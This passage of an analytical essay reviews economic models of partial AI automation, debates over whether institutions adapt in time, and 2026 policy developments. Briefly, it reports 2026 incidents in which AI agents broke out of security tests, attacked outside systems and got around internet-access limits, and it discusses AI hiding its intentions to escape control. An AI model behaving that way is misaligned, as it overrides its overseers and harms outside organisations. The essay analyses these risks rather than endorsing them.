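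The 2026 evidence moderately favours research being automated before most other work. It gives less support to the silent path as a whole, which needs a sudden breakthrough, because these companies describe gradual gains and publish them. It fits a path that Forethought doesn't list, in which research speeds up first, but gradually and in public. Support for the turbocharged economy is weaker so far, since growth has been ordinary outside a few places that supply AI hardware.

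A single doubling of research speed is also consistent with both sides of the dispute about an explosion. METR should find a larger speedup each time it repeats the exercise if AI's gains feed back into better AI, but the speedup should level off if experiments are the limit.

### Changes in how people find information

There is much less evidence for the epistemics-first path. ChatGPT already reaches enough people to change how a society forms its opinions, but the path requires people and institutions to rely on AI when they make important decisions together.

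Researchers at OpenAI now take many questions to AI that they used to take to colleagues. Several teams there used to hold regular sessions where researchers could get help with experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers turned to coding agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts in a main internal help channel also declined, and as far as the company knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people. This is only weak evidence for the path, because the questions are technical and a failed experiment soon reveals a wrong answer, whereas voters and ministers are rarely corrected so quickly.

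Forethought expects this change to come in stages. Experimental tools would come first, followed by products that, like social media, affect how people deal with one another without much altering the balance of power. Eventually there would be something comparable to literacy or liberal democracy. Chatbots have reached the scale of social media, but it would be far stronger evidence of the last stage if rival governments reached an agreement only because both trusted the same AI forecasts.

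We can infer little about 2036 from the lack of such evidence in 2026. Forethought quotes a writer who made an optimistic case in 1991 for hypertext, the system of linked documents on which the web runs, but still thought it would be hard for hypertext to reach as many readers as serious books do. The web reached more within a few years.

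## Economic models of partial automation

Economists usually model the economy's work as a list of tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. Whether AI changes society before it can do every task depends largely on what happens to output while it can do only some of them.

### When part of the work becomes free

Suppose ten people process insurance claims. Five read the documents, five phone the customers, and every claim needs both steps. AI then does all the reading instantly and at no cost. The office can now process twice as many claims if the five readers start phoning customers, but no more than before if they leave, because there are still only five people making the calls.

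The same reasoning applies to a whole economy. If AI does a share f of the work for free and people move to the rest, each remaining task gets 1/(1−f) times as many workers. Output can then grow to at most 1/(1−f) times its old level, which is 2 times with 50% automation, 5 times with 80% and 20 times with 95%. Real gains would be smaller if the AI cost something to run, some people could not switch tasks, or equipment ran short.

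Most of the growth comes late. Automating the first half of the work doubles output, and so does raising the automated share from 90% to 95%. If AI takes over another 5% of the original work every year, output grows by 5% in the first year, 10% in the tenth, 25% in the sixteenth and 100% in the nineteenth. AI improves steadily, but most people would notice a boom only near the end. Output still triples in the four years before the first year in which it doubles, so this economy would pass Christiano's test for a slow takeoff.

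The 1/(1−f) limit assumes that every product needs its tasks in fixed proportions. In practice the office might check documents more thoroughly and phone fewer customers. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0 when the proportions are fixed and higher when they are flexible. As long as it is below 1, the limit becomes:

[1/(1−f)]^(1/(1−σ))

| Share of work automated | Greatest output, σ = 0 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 |
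|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 2.4 times | 4 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 7.5 times | 25 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 42 times | 400 times |

The more easily tasks can substitute for one another, the less automation is needed for a given rise in output. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0, output cannot double until 50% of tasks are automated, but if σ is 0.5, it can double at 29%. If σ is 1 or more, there is no limit on output.

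These figures assume that workers move from automated tasks to the remaining ones. If nobody changes tasks and σ is 0.5, automating 80% of tasks can multiply output by at most 5, instead of 25.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

In 2023 Tom Davidson modelled how quickly AI would go from doing some of the work to doing all of it, and summarised the model in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. He started with a guess at how much computation it would take to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020, with a median of 10^36 arithmetic operations. Better algorithms reduce this requirement every year, while cheaper chips and higher spending let companies buy more computation.

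His main measure of takeoff is the time from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do 100%. Each task counts in proportion to what people earn doing it. "Readily" means that rearranging the work around AI would be profitable and would take an organisation less than a year. This measures capability takeoff, not impact takeoff.

Davidson's best guess was that the step from 20% to 100% needs 10,000 times as much effective computation, which also counts improvements in algorithms. He expected effective computation to grow at least fivefold a year by then, and perhaps a hundredfold. The step would take nearly six years at the lower rate and two at the higher. Part of the speed comes from AI doing some of the research on chips and algorithms. In his simulations, this shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

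His probabilities all assume that AGI arrives by 2100:

| What he measured | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in the world economy | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| The same, if AGI needs only about 10^31 operations | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| 20% to 100% of AI research tasks | 10% | 30% | 70% |

Takeoff is shorter when he measures it across the world economy because he expects AI research to be further automated by the time AI can do 20% of all cognitive work.

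The 10,000-fold gap is the model's weakest assumption. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, which would correspond to about ten times as much training computation. If chimpanzees could never have done 20% of human tasks, the gap might be only about tenfold. But Davidson thought people might already have automated over 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700 with methods that would never do the rest. If AI's abilities are similarly uneven across tasks, the gap could be far larger than 10,000-fold.

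Davidson guessed that when AI could do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, AI research would be going 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast as without AI. METR's 2026 estimates for Anthropic imply a speedup of about 1.8. By his figures, AI that capable could add around $10 trillion a year to world output, roughly a hundred times what Anthropic and OpenAI now earn together. Either AI has automated more of AI research, relative to other work, than he expected, or people aren't using much of what AI could do elsewhere. One company's speed on well-specified tasks is too little evidence to tell which.

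Davidson expected the use of AI to lag behind its abilities. He thought that if AI did what people wanted, its deployment would take about ten years to grow from 20% to more than 95% of economic tasks, though its abilities might grow that much in about three. He gave about a 15% chance that some AI would be able to disempower humanity before AI added $3 trillion a year to world output. That much added output corresponds to automating only about 6% of cognitive tasks, so the 15% is roughly his estimate for something like Forethought's silent path.

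Even if AI automated all cognitive work, the need for physical work would limit output. AI could design a building, for example, but people or machines would still have to build it. In the growth model behind Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, unlimited cognitive work raises output only about fourfold if equipment and technology stay the same.

### GATE

Davidson had to forecast how fast spending on AI would grow. In GATE, a model that Epoch AI released in March 2025, spending depends on what AI is expected to earn. Its technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a loop with three parts. Investment pays for chips and research, which give AI more computation. More computation lets AI do a larger share of tasks, with more "digital workers" on each. The extra output then pays for more investment. Output is:

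Y = A × T^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

T is the combined work of people and AI, K is equipment other than AI's computers, and F is land and natural resources, which cannot grow. The exponents α and μ set how much equipment and land matter. A is the general level of technology, which stays constant. T works like the insurance office example, with a default elasticity of about 0.6.

An elasticity of 0.6 is high enough for rapid growth well before full automation. With 30% of tasks automated, an unlimited number of digital workers could raise T about 2.5 times. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the world economy grows by more than 20% a year at 30% automation in the default simulation. Growth of more than 30% a year, which economists often call explosive, requires AI to do 50% to 70% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho had not expected growth to rise so early.

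They then added three obstacles to the model: AI companies earned only part of the value of their research, investors saw a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks, and workers could never change tasks. With all three, growth was still 12% a year when 40% of tasks were automated, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak. At that rate, world output would double in about six years.

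The default simulation also predicts 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely, and $25 trillion of AI investment in 2025. That investment is about 24% of world output and 50 times the $500 billion announced for OpenAI's Stargate project. It is so large because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so making AI able to do all their work sooner would be worth a huge investment. Adding investor uncertainty and the difficulty of earning money from research to the simulation reduces investment to about 15% of world output.

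Potlogea and Ho take the difference partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI, though they admit the model may be wrong. An error in the model seems more likely. In GATE, a single planner makes every investment decision for the whole world and, by default, knows that AI will eventually be able to do every task. Real investors do not know that, and a company cannot collect most of the benefit of automating the world. The planner is GATE's weakest assumption, and it makes the dates much less reliable than the relation between automation and growth.

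Other simplifications in Epoch AI's *GATE* model (2025) bias its growth estimates in both directions. AI in the model cannot speed up science outside AI, which makes growth too slow, but it can replace plumbers without robots, which makes growth too fast. When it announced the model, Epoch AI gave a range of 2 to 20 times the usual 3% growth over roughly a decade and advised against treating any result as a precise forecast.

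### Wages before full automation

Output can grow throughout the transition while wages first rise and then collapse. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Machines can do more of these tasks over time, and people move to the ones that remain. Automation makes the economy richer, so the remaining human work becomes more valuable. But it also crowds people into fewer tasks, which makes their labor less scarce.

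The following figures illustrate the model and are not Korinek and Suh's own. They apply the model's formulas to an economy whose machines could produce ten times as much as its workers if machines could do everything. The elasticity is 0.5, and the number of machines is fixed.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage per worker | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
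| 25% | 1.8 | 1.7 | 99% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages peak at about 70% automation and fall by three quarters by 90%. Rising wages are therefore poor evidence that workers are safe, since wages would also rise during most of the automation that leads to a collapse.

Building more machines can postpone a fall in wages, because it makes labour scarce again. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and investment. With their parameter values, and if there are some tasks machines can never do, wages keep rising as long as machines take over no more than 18% of the remaining tasks each year. In their business-as-usual scenario, machines take over 1% each year, and output and wages both grow by about 2% a year, much as they have for a century.

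In two other scenarios, machines do everything after 20 years and after 5 years, the range Geoffrey Hinton gave for AGI in 2023. Wages collapse before automation is complete in both, after about three years in the faster one. With the starting values used, the final wage is nearly two thirds below the initial one. Output eventually grows by 18% a year, but that figure depends directly on the assumption that each unit of machinery produces half its own value a year. If it produced 30% instead, growth would be 8%.

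In a fourth scenario, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks, leaving a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse, but start growing again around the ninth year, once the economy has built enough machines. To workers in the first few years, this would look much like the approach of full automation.

Small changes to the model can reverse its results:

- If scarce minerals or land earn 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, because the shortage holds back investment in machines.
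- If AI also speeds up research, it can raise wages along with profits.
- If society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything.

Korinek and Suh assume the dates of full automation, so their scenarios are not evidence about how long the intermediate period will last. Their most questionable assumption, when applied to daily life, is that one household represents everybody and owns all the machines, so it gains in profits whatever it loses in wages. But a bookkeeper with no investments would receive only the wage, and most of the profits would go to people who had invested in AI companies.

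### Acemoglu's low estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects far less from AI. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a 2024 working paper later published in a journal, he estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Total factor productivity is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment.

He multiplied the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. For example, if AI affects 5% of tasks and cuts their cost by 13%, productivity rises by about 0.65%. He took both quantities from existing studies, and thought the result might even be too high because early studies mostly cover tasks that are easy for AI.

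Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied that other choices of evidence give a much larger number. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives Aghion and Bunel's estimate as 0.7 percentage points a year, or about 7% over the decade. Ten years of evidence will settle this, because the two sides mostly disagree about measurable quantities. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over three years, a rate between the two estimates.

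A different reply is that Acemoglu's method suits only small changes. If 5% of work becomes free, the method gives a 5% gain in output, close to the 5.3% from the insurance-office formula. If half becomes free, it gives a 50% gain, although output could double. Its weakest assumption is therefore that AI will keep affecting a small share of tasks. *contra acemoglu on ai* gives simple writing, translation and classification as obvious examples of the automation he has in mind. His estimate could be right for AI of that kind, and Davidson's and Epoch AI's models could still be right about AI that does half of all cognitive work.

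### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti also built their own model, using American data since 1950. They call tasks "weak links" because the scarcest task limits total output, so unlimited software would not make up for a shortage of electricians.

Their historical results suggest that partial automation is not new. Machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, the American private sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023, even with machines improving as they did. Yet growth stayed steady, because the slow improvement in human work limited overall growth.

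They then simulated the future with AI automating research as well as production. If automation follows its historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI lets the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, output becomes infinite around 2060. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the date marks where the model breaks down. Growth accelerates in both cases but explodes only when machines take over the last weak links.

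The history rests on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". They asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated each year. In their March 2026 draft, they warn that the numbers may change. Less than three weeks before that draft, Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cited the paper for 4% higher output by 2040 and an explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), objects that even Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, which reaches 13% growth by 2040, automates work too late, and expects at least 30%.

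*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a much earlier date by focusing on research. Better software helps researchers in other fields, whose discoveries help software in turn, and the extra output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the combined effect of these feedback loops outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In their simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors is enough to make output infinite within six years.

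Their result also holds when there are bottlenecks, provided that automation advances fast enough. The main disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is therefore about how long it will take to automate the last human tasks. In both papers, AI can speed up its own development and human tasks can slow growth.

Research may also be hard to divide among a vast number of AIs. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that in standard growth models, research speeds up by the same proportion every time the number of researchers doubles. That is plausible when a laboratory grows from ten people to twenty, but much less plausible when a billion AI researchers become two billion, because somebody has to divide a problem into a billion useful parts and put the answers together.

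Some tasks might also stay unautomated however cheap computation becomes. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds physical work to a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo. Restrepo calls a task a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that task done or the value of doing a little more of it. If machines could never do one essential physical task, people would keep doing it even with unlimited computation. If machines could do it but it was expensive, people would keep doing it only while computation remained limited.

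### Whether automation creates new work

Most of these models assume a fixed list of tasks, though every earlier wave of automation created new jobs. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) allows new tasks to be added. The paper's example is prompt engineering, or writing good instructions for AI. New tasks would give displaced workers other work to do and might keep the economy partly automated for much longer.

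Korinek and Suh use the same example to argue the opposite. A prompt engineer decides what result to aim for, writes a request, reads the answer and judges whether to try again, all of which people did long before chatbots. If new jobs only recombine old skills, a machine with all the old skills can do the new jobs as soon as they appear.

Jones and Tonetti treat most of what looks new as a new way of doing an old task. For example, farmers have tilled soil by hand, with an ox and plough, and now with satellite-guided tractors. They also note that if every product needs every task, adding a task can reduce output because it adds another possible point of failure.

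New work would probably still help workers during the intermediate period, because AI would take time to learn it and firms would take time to adopt AI. Korinek and Suh's argument is strongest at the end of the period, when machines already have nearly every human skill.

### How long the period lasts

| Model | Growth | Length of the transition |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Not his main measure | About 3 years in ability, about 10 in use |
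| GATE | 12% to over 20% a year at 30–40% automation | Roughly a decade |
| Korinek and Suh | 2% a year with gradual automation, 18% after full automation | 5 or 20 years by assumption, or without end |
| Acemoglu | Less than 0.1 percentage points a year extra | No transformation within ten years |
| Jones and Tonetti | 2.5% a year by 2075, or an explosion | Until about 2060, or beyond 2075 |
| Davidson and colleagues | An explosion | Under 6 years once software research is automated |

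The models share most of their mathematics, so their estimates range from about three years to more than fifty mainly because their inputs differ. The most important inputs are how fast AI takes over the hardest tasks and how much the economy depends on those tasks, and nobody can yet measure either well. Data from the first 20% of automation are also a poor guide, because they could look the same whether the last tasks are automated quickly or never.

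A long transition could still bring large changes. Under the insurance-office formula, an economy stuck at 80% automation would be up to five times as rich as before, and four fifths of its old work would have disappeared. The intermediate period might even have ended by then under Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, which requires only that AI can do work accounting for more than half of all wages or most full-time jobs.

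### What the models leave out

The models include prices and wages but almost no politics. GATE has a planner but no elections, strikes or rival countries. Its workers either change occupation instantly or never work again, and the technical paper acknowledges that retraining, job searches and moving house are missing. The model also omits the market power of AI companies and people's wish to work less as they grow richer. A government might respond to 20% unemployment by taxing or banning the automation that produces the growth, but users of the model would have to add that response themselves.

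The models also omit the changes in persuasion, trust and collective decisions that Forethought expects on its epistemics-first path. Their lists of tasks don't include events such as a deepfake swinging an election, and Kokotajlo's point of no return could pass without changing any variable in GATE.

A few economists do include danger in their models. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes work by Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which society does best to adopt a transformative technology gradually if its harms are uncertain and fall partly on people who did not cause them. Charles Jones has also weighed AI's contribution to growth against the risk that it ends humanity.

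In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring the harms sooner. AI has to take over the vast majority of essential tasks to raise growth substantially, but someone with an AI that is superhuman only at programming could do great damage by attacking just one of them, for example by hacking the financial system. In the insurance office example, automating the reading and moving everyone to the phones doubles the number of claims handled, while cutting off the phones reduces it to zero.

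## Whether institutions adapt before transformative AI arrives

Voters, regulators and striking workers could redirect or stop the automation that growth models describe. Writers disagree about how institutions will respond to weaker AI. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, expects strong regulation, while Yudkowsky expects governments to react badly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think slow adoption will give institutions decades to adapt. Jan Kulveit and his co-authors fear that institutions will keep their form while people lose influence over them.

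Societies often adapt to dangerous products. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point to Britain, where pedestrian deaths and smoking rose and later fell. They note that some adaptation is spontaneous but that planning usually helps. Both declines took decades, so they don't show that a society could adapt in a few years.

### A public that pays attention

In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Barnett (2023) argued that many stories about AI disaster depend on an "inattentive humanity". In one story he discusses, someone uses AI to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and the public forgets it as quickly as it would an oil spill. A reader of that story objected that people understand oil spills, whereas this harm would come from a poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year.

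Barnett expects governments to tighten the rules on AI because he expects it to progress gradually. As companies release stronger systems, he argues, researchers can demonstrate how they fail and the public becomes more afraid of losing control of AI. By late 2023 leading scientists had signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, Britain had hosted a safety summit and President Biden had issued an executive order on AI. AI's economic effects were still tiny, so governments seemed to be acting on what they expected AI to become.

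Yudkowsky once pictured a small team in a basement building a program that could improve itself. In 2017 he argued that no event would ever make it common knowledge that the time to act had come. Barnett replied that the basement scenario now looked very unlikely. He gave a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt sensible rules for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. These rules might require developers to test a model in a simulation or question it after altering its internal settings.

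He worried more about poorly targeted rules than about a lack of rules. A 1998 American copyright law made it illegal to break digital locks even when no unlawful copying followed, and some critics think it discouraged security research.

The main difficulty for Barnett is that people can watch the same accident and disagree about whether it is a warning or an easily patched bug. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed a volatile and sometimes hostile persona called Sydney. The essayist Gwern concluded that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation" (quoted in a reader's comment on Elmore, 2025). Elmore's essay, *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, criticises campaigners who count on a small disaster to win people over without further effort.

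Engineers may also learn very little from an accident. *Will there be warning shots?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025) says that AI companies respond to unexpected behaviour by retraining the system until the behaviour is rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* says that political groups now get their news from such different sources that they may not hear the same warning.

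Attention to AI risk can also fade. Barnett called Biden's executive order on AI a clear sign that society would take the risk seriously, but Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. There is still plenty of time for Barnett's forecast to come true, but the revocation counts against treating an early order as the first step toward steadily tighter regulation.

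### Governments reacting in their own ways

Christiano had predicted that extremely powerful AI would arrive in a world where everyone was probably "already freaking out". In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky answered with the example of Covid. He said that rich countries had mostly secured their own vaccines and were not rushing to build more factories, and that the American drug regulator was still working at its leisurely pace. He acknowledged that the world was alarmed, but said that politicians had "their own ways of reacting" and didn't even discuss the measures he thought obvious.

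He argued that alarm doesn't determine which policies a government chooses, and he doubted that responses grow in proportion to harm. The attacks of 11 September 2001 caused an enormous reaction, but there had been no news story a tenth as big a year earlier. If AI accidents follow that pattern, several could pass with little response before one leads to sweeping, hurried laws.

AI companies might misread the signs too. Yudkowsky imagined an early system that avoids doing things its operators would object to, and thought they would most likely be pleased with its good behaviour. If they instead recognised the danger and stopped, he thought some other group would go ahead.

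Covid is weaker evidence for this view than it first appears. Within weeks, many governments closed schools and borders and paid millions of people to stay at home. The American regulator authorised a vaccine less than a year after scientists identified the virus, far sooner than usual. Governments were slow to expand vaccine supply, but they used emergency powers quickly and sometimes drastically. But a year could still be much too slow for AI if takeoff lasts days or months.

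Barnett and Yudkowsky disagree more about whether governments will correct their mistakes than about whether they will act. Barnett expects regulators to adjust as researchers gather evidence of deception. For that to happen, AI failures must be visible and survivable for long enough that people can learn from them. Yudkowsky doubts that people will get that chance, because he expects a capable AI to hide its intentions until it can carry them out.

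### Slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions will have far more time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and predict that its transformative effects will take decades. They don't mean that the effects will be small or easy to predict.

In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides the spread of AI into four stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can happen, and uses software as an example. Researchers first develop a capability, such as a language model. A company turns it into a product, such as a code editor. Individuals then learn to make simple apps with it, and finally organisations and laws change to suit it. Factories adopted electricity in a similar way, and gained most only after their owners had rearranged the machines and the work.

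A product can be available to everyone long before it changes much. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, report that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. In surveys of American doctors, 11% said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2023, and 12% said so in 2024. Better AI would not by itself remove such delays. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, though the drawbacks are obvious. In law, if two competing firms both draft faster, they may just send each other more documents.

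Narayanan and Kapoor think slow diffusion matters for safety because AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. Slow deployment could therefore give regulators, employers and users many chances to step in. They recommend resilience, which means preparing institutions to respond to harms that nobody foresaw. They point out that observers widely expected people to use AI to manipulate elections, which had not happened by September 2025, while delusions linked to chatbots surprised most people. According to the legal review site Jotwell, their argument against early laws does not extend to laws on present harms, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

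*AI is Not Normal Technology* agrees that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. *Lab vs. Life* questions the claim that each advance in AI must wait until the previous one is in wide use. If companies can learn enough from simulated tasks and their own staff, they might build several generations of AI while a hospital is still adopting one. This would produce the widening gap that Finney called social shear.

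A more serious problem is that some dangers don't depend on diffusion. An AI that escapes from a laboratory, or that greatly speeds up research inside one, can cause harm before any outside organisation has adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the main limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so an AI can't overcome them by improving its own design. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, which they thought was nowhere close. Since then, AI companies have reported that AI does a large part of their research work. People still direct that work, but the assumption that recursive self-improvement is far off looks weaker than it did in 2025.

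### Institutions that keep their form

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a danger that could grow even if every AI system followed its instructions. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, protesting and choosing what to buy. They also influence institutions by being needed, because companies need workers and customers, and armies need soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. If AI takes over the work, people lose that influence, and their votes and boycotts lose much of their force too.

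The first step is economic. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending and workers receive about 60% of output as pay. Businesses grow coffee because people with wages want to drink it. Competition pushes a firm to give AI its routine work and then its decisions, since a rival that does not wait for human approval can act faster. Employing people also brings payroll taxes and safety rules, while AI has few equivalents. Expecting automation can also speed it up, because a student who thinks AI will soon do accounting has less reason to study it, which leaves fewer accountants and gives firms more reason to automate.

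People could grow richer from investments or state payments while their share of total spending shrank. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, automated businesses outbid people for land and energy, and some people can no longer afford what they need to live.

The second step is cultural. Ideas and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so a custom that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI can write, recommend and repeat ideas without people. Sydney is a small early example. Users posted its conversations online, the posts entered the data used to train later models, and other companies' models could then adopt the same persona with little prompting. AI can also offer patience and affection that people struggle to find elsewhere. Someone who gets news, advice and friendship from AI would depend on it for much of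 their understanding of the world.

Human culture might even flourish in such a society while mattering less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose communities have little influence in the states around them.

The third step is political. States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army, which gives even autocrats some reason to educate the population and avoid provoking it. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Taxes on AI profits could put any state in the same position. Automated forces under the government's control would also remove the possibility that soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to write new laws and interpret existing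 ones.

People could lose bargaining power with their government if it came to rely on automated companies for most of its revenue. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending. A general strike that halved those taxes would cut its revenue by 40%. If automated companies supplied 80% of revenue and people's taxes only 20%, the same strike would cut it by 10%.

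Using one institution to correct another can make matters worse. A government might replace lost wages with generous payments, but citizens would then depend on the state just as it stopped depending on them. Meanwhile, companies that profit from automation could spend their growing wealth on lobbying and advertising.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this account includes only the feedback that makes things worse. People who lose work or status usually fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s. The workers AI threatens are often highly skilled and may be better at organising. Jedlička imagines a conflict between people whose incomes depend on AI and people it has pushed aside, with different outcomes in China, Europe and the United States.

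Jedlička also distinguishes the technological singularity from a "social singularity", in which people react so strongly to the expected arrival of superhuman AI that they change its development before it comes. This resembles Barnett's view, but Jedlička allows for revolts and crackdowns as well as regulation. He admits he cannot predict the timing.

His examples show that people resist, but not that they win. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect on the machines. American screenwriters did win rules on AI through a strike in 2023, when studios still needed writers. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose this kind of leverage, and they think surveillance could let a state stop unrest before it spreads. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest early in the process and much weaker if people wait to resist until their work no longer matters.

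### Incidents and pauses in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked another company's systems. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. These incidents happened during testing, which counts against the idea that AI's risks arise only at deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that stronger barriers around the tests might have prevented the incidents without a breakthrough in AI design.

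OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month. In September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access, the company announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of a successor to Astra after the new model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

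The pauses support Barnett's argument, since a leading company made real sacrifices before any catastrophe. But OpenAI paused voluntarily and could choose to resume. Most of the computing power freed by its August restrictions on Astra had also gone to other models.

### Announcements

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI promised to match it. The other two steps need agreement from rivals and governments. Neither this essay nor the "Pacing the Frontier" letter is binding. Both fit Jedlička's idea that expectations can change behaviour before the technology arrives, though his social singularity would require a change in the direction of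 development, not just promises.

Later that month Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. This outcome is closer to what Yudkowsky expected, because an alarmed government acted but left the companies to police themselves.

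The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The agreement supports Barnett's claim that governments are paying attention. The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it does not stop either country from going ahead when the other holds back, which was Yudkowsky's concern.

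### Binding rules

The European Union has gone furthest in law. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can demand information, evaluate models and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is good evidence for Barnett's view, because companies cannot simply withdraw from the rules as they could from a pledge.

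Yet the EU also postponed its requirements for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and lending, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The EU therefore gained power over the companies that develop AI while delaying its rules for many uses of it. Narayanan and Kapoor would have preferred more emphasis on regulating how AI is used than on regulating its developers.

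American states have passed binding laws too. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, including some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. The law comes closer to Barnett's forecast than anything in the White House accord, but it does not require the tests for deception that he listed. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers the most advanced models, takes effect in January 2027. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's focus on deployment.

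Even modest early laws can have a long influence. Jedlička's example is the British Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a dispute between railway companies over the width of their tracks. State rules on AI could similarly become a national standard, unless Congress overrides them.

None of these measures deals with the process Kulveit and colleagues describe. Developers could report every incident and pass every audit while governments came to depend on AI companies for revenue. There is little direct evidence of this so far, since most firms report no change in employment. But AI investment already supports economic growth, which gives governments a reason to avoid slowing it. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of output separately from that of labour and capital, along with the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. The European and state laws do not require anyone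 to collect either figure.

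## What surveys and forecasting platforms say about the years before

Kulveit and colleagues want governments to record how much of the economy AI runs. Forecasters try to predict such figures years in advance, so they have to turn vague worries into questions with checkable answers. For example, "Will people come to depend on AI for affection?" becomes "What share of American adults will say in 2030 that they use AI for companionship?"

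Once the outcome is known, the organisers can score the forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, a common method squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 80% to an event that happens scores 0.04, and someone who gave it 30% scores 0.49. Some changes have no official statistic, so question writers ask people to predict a later judgement, such as whether most members of an expert panel will agree that AGI exists.

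### The LEAP panel

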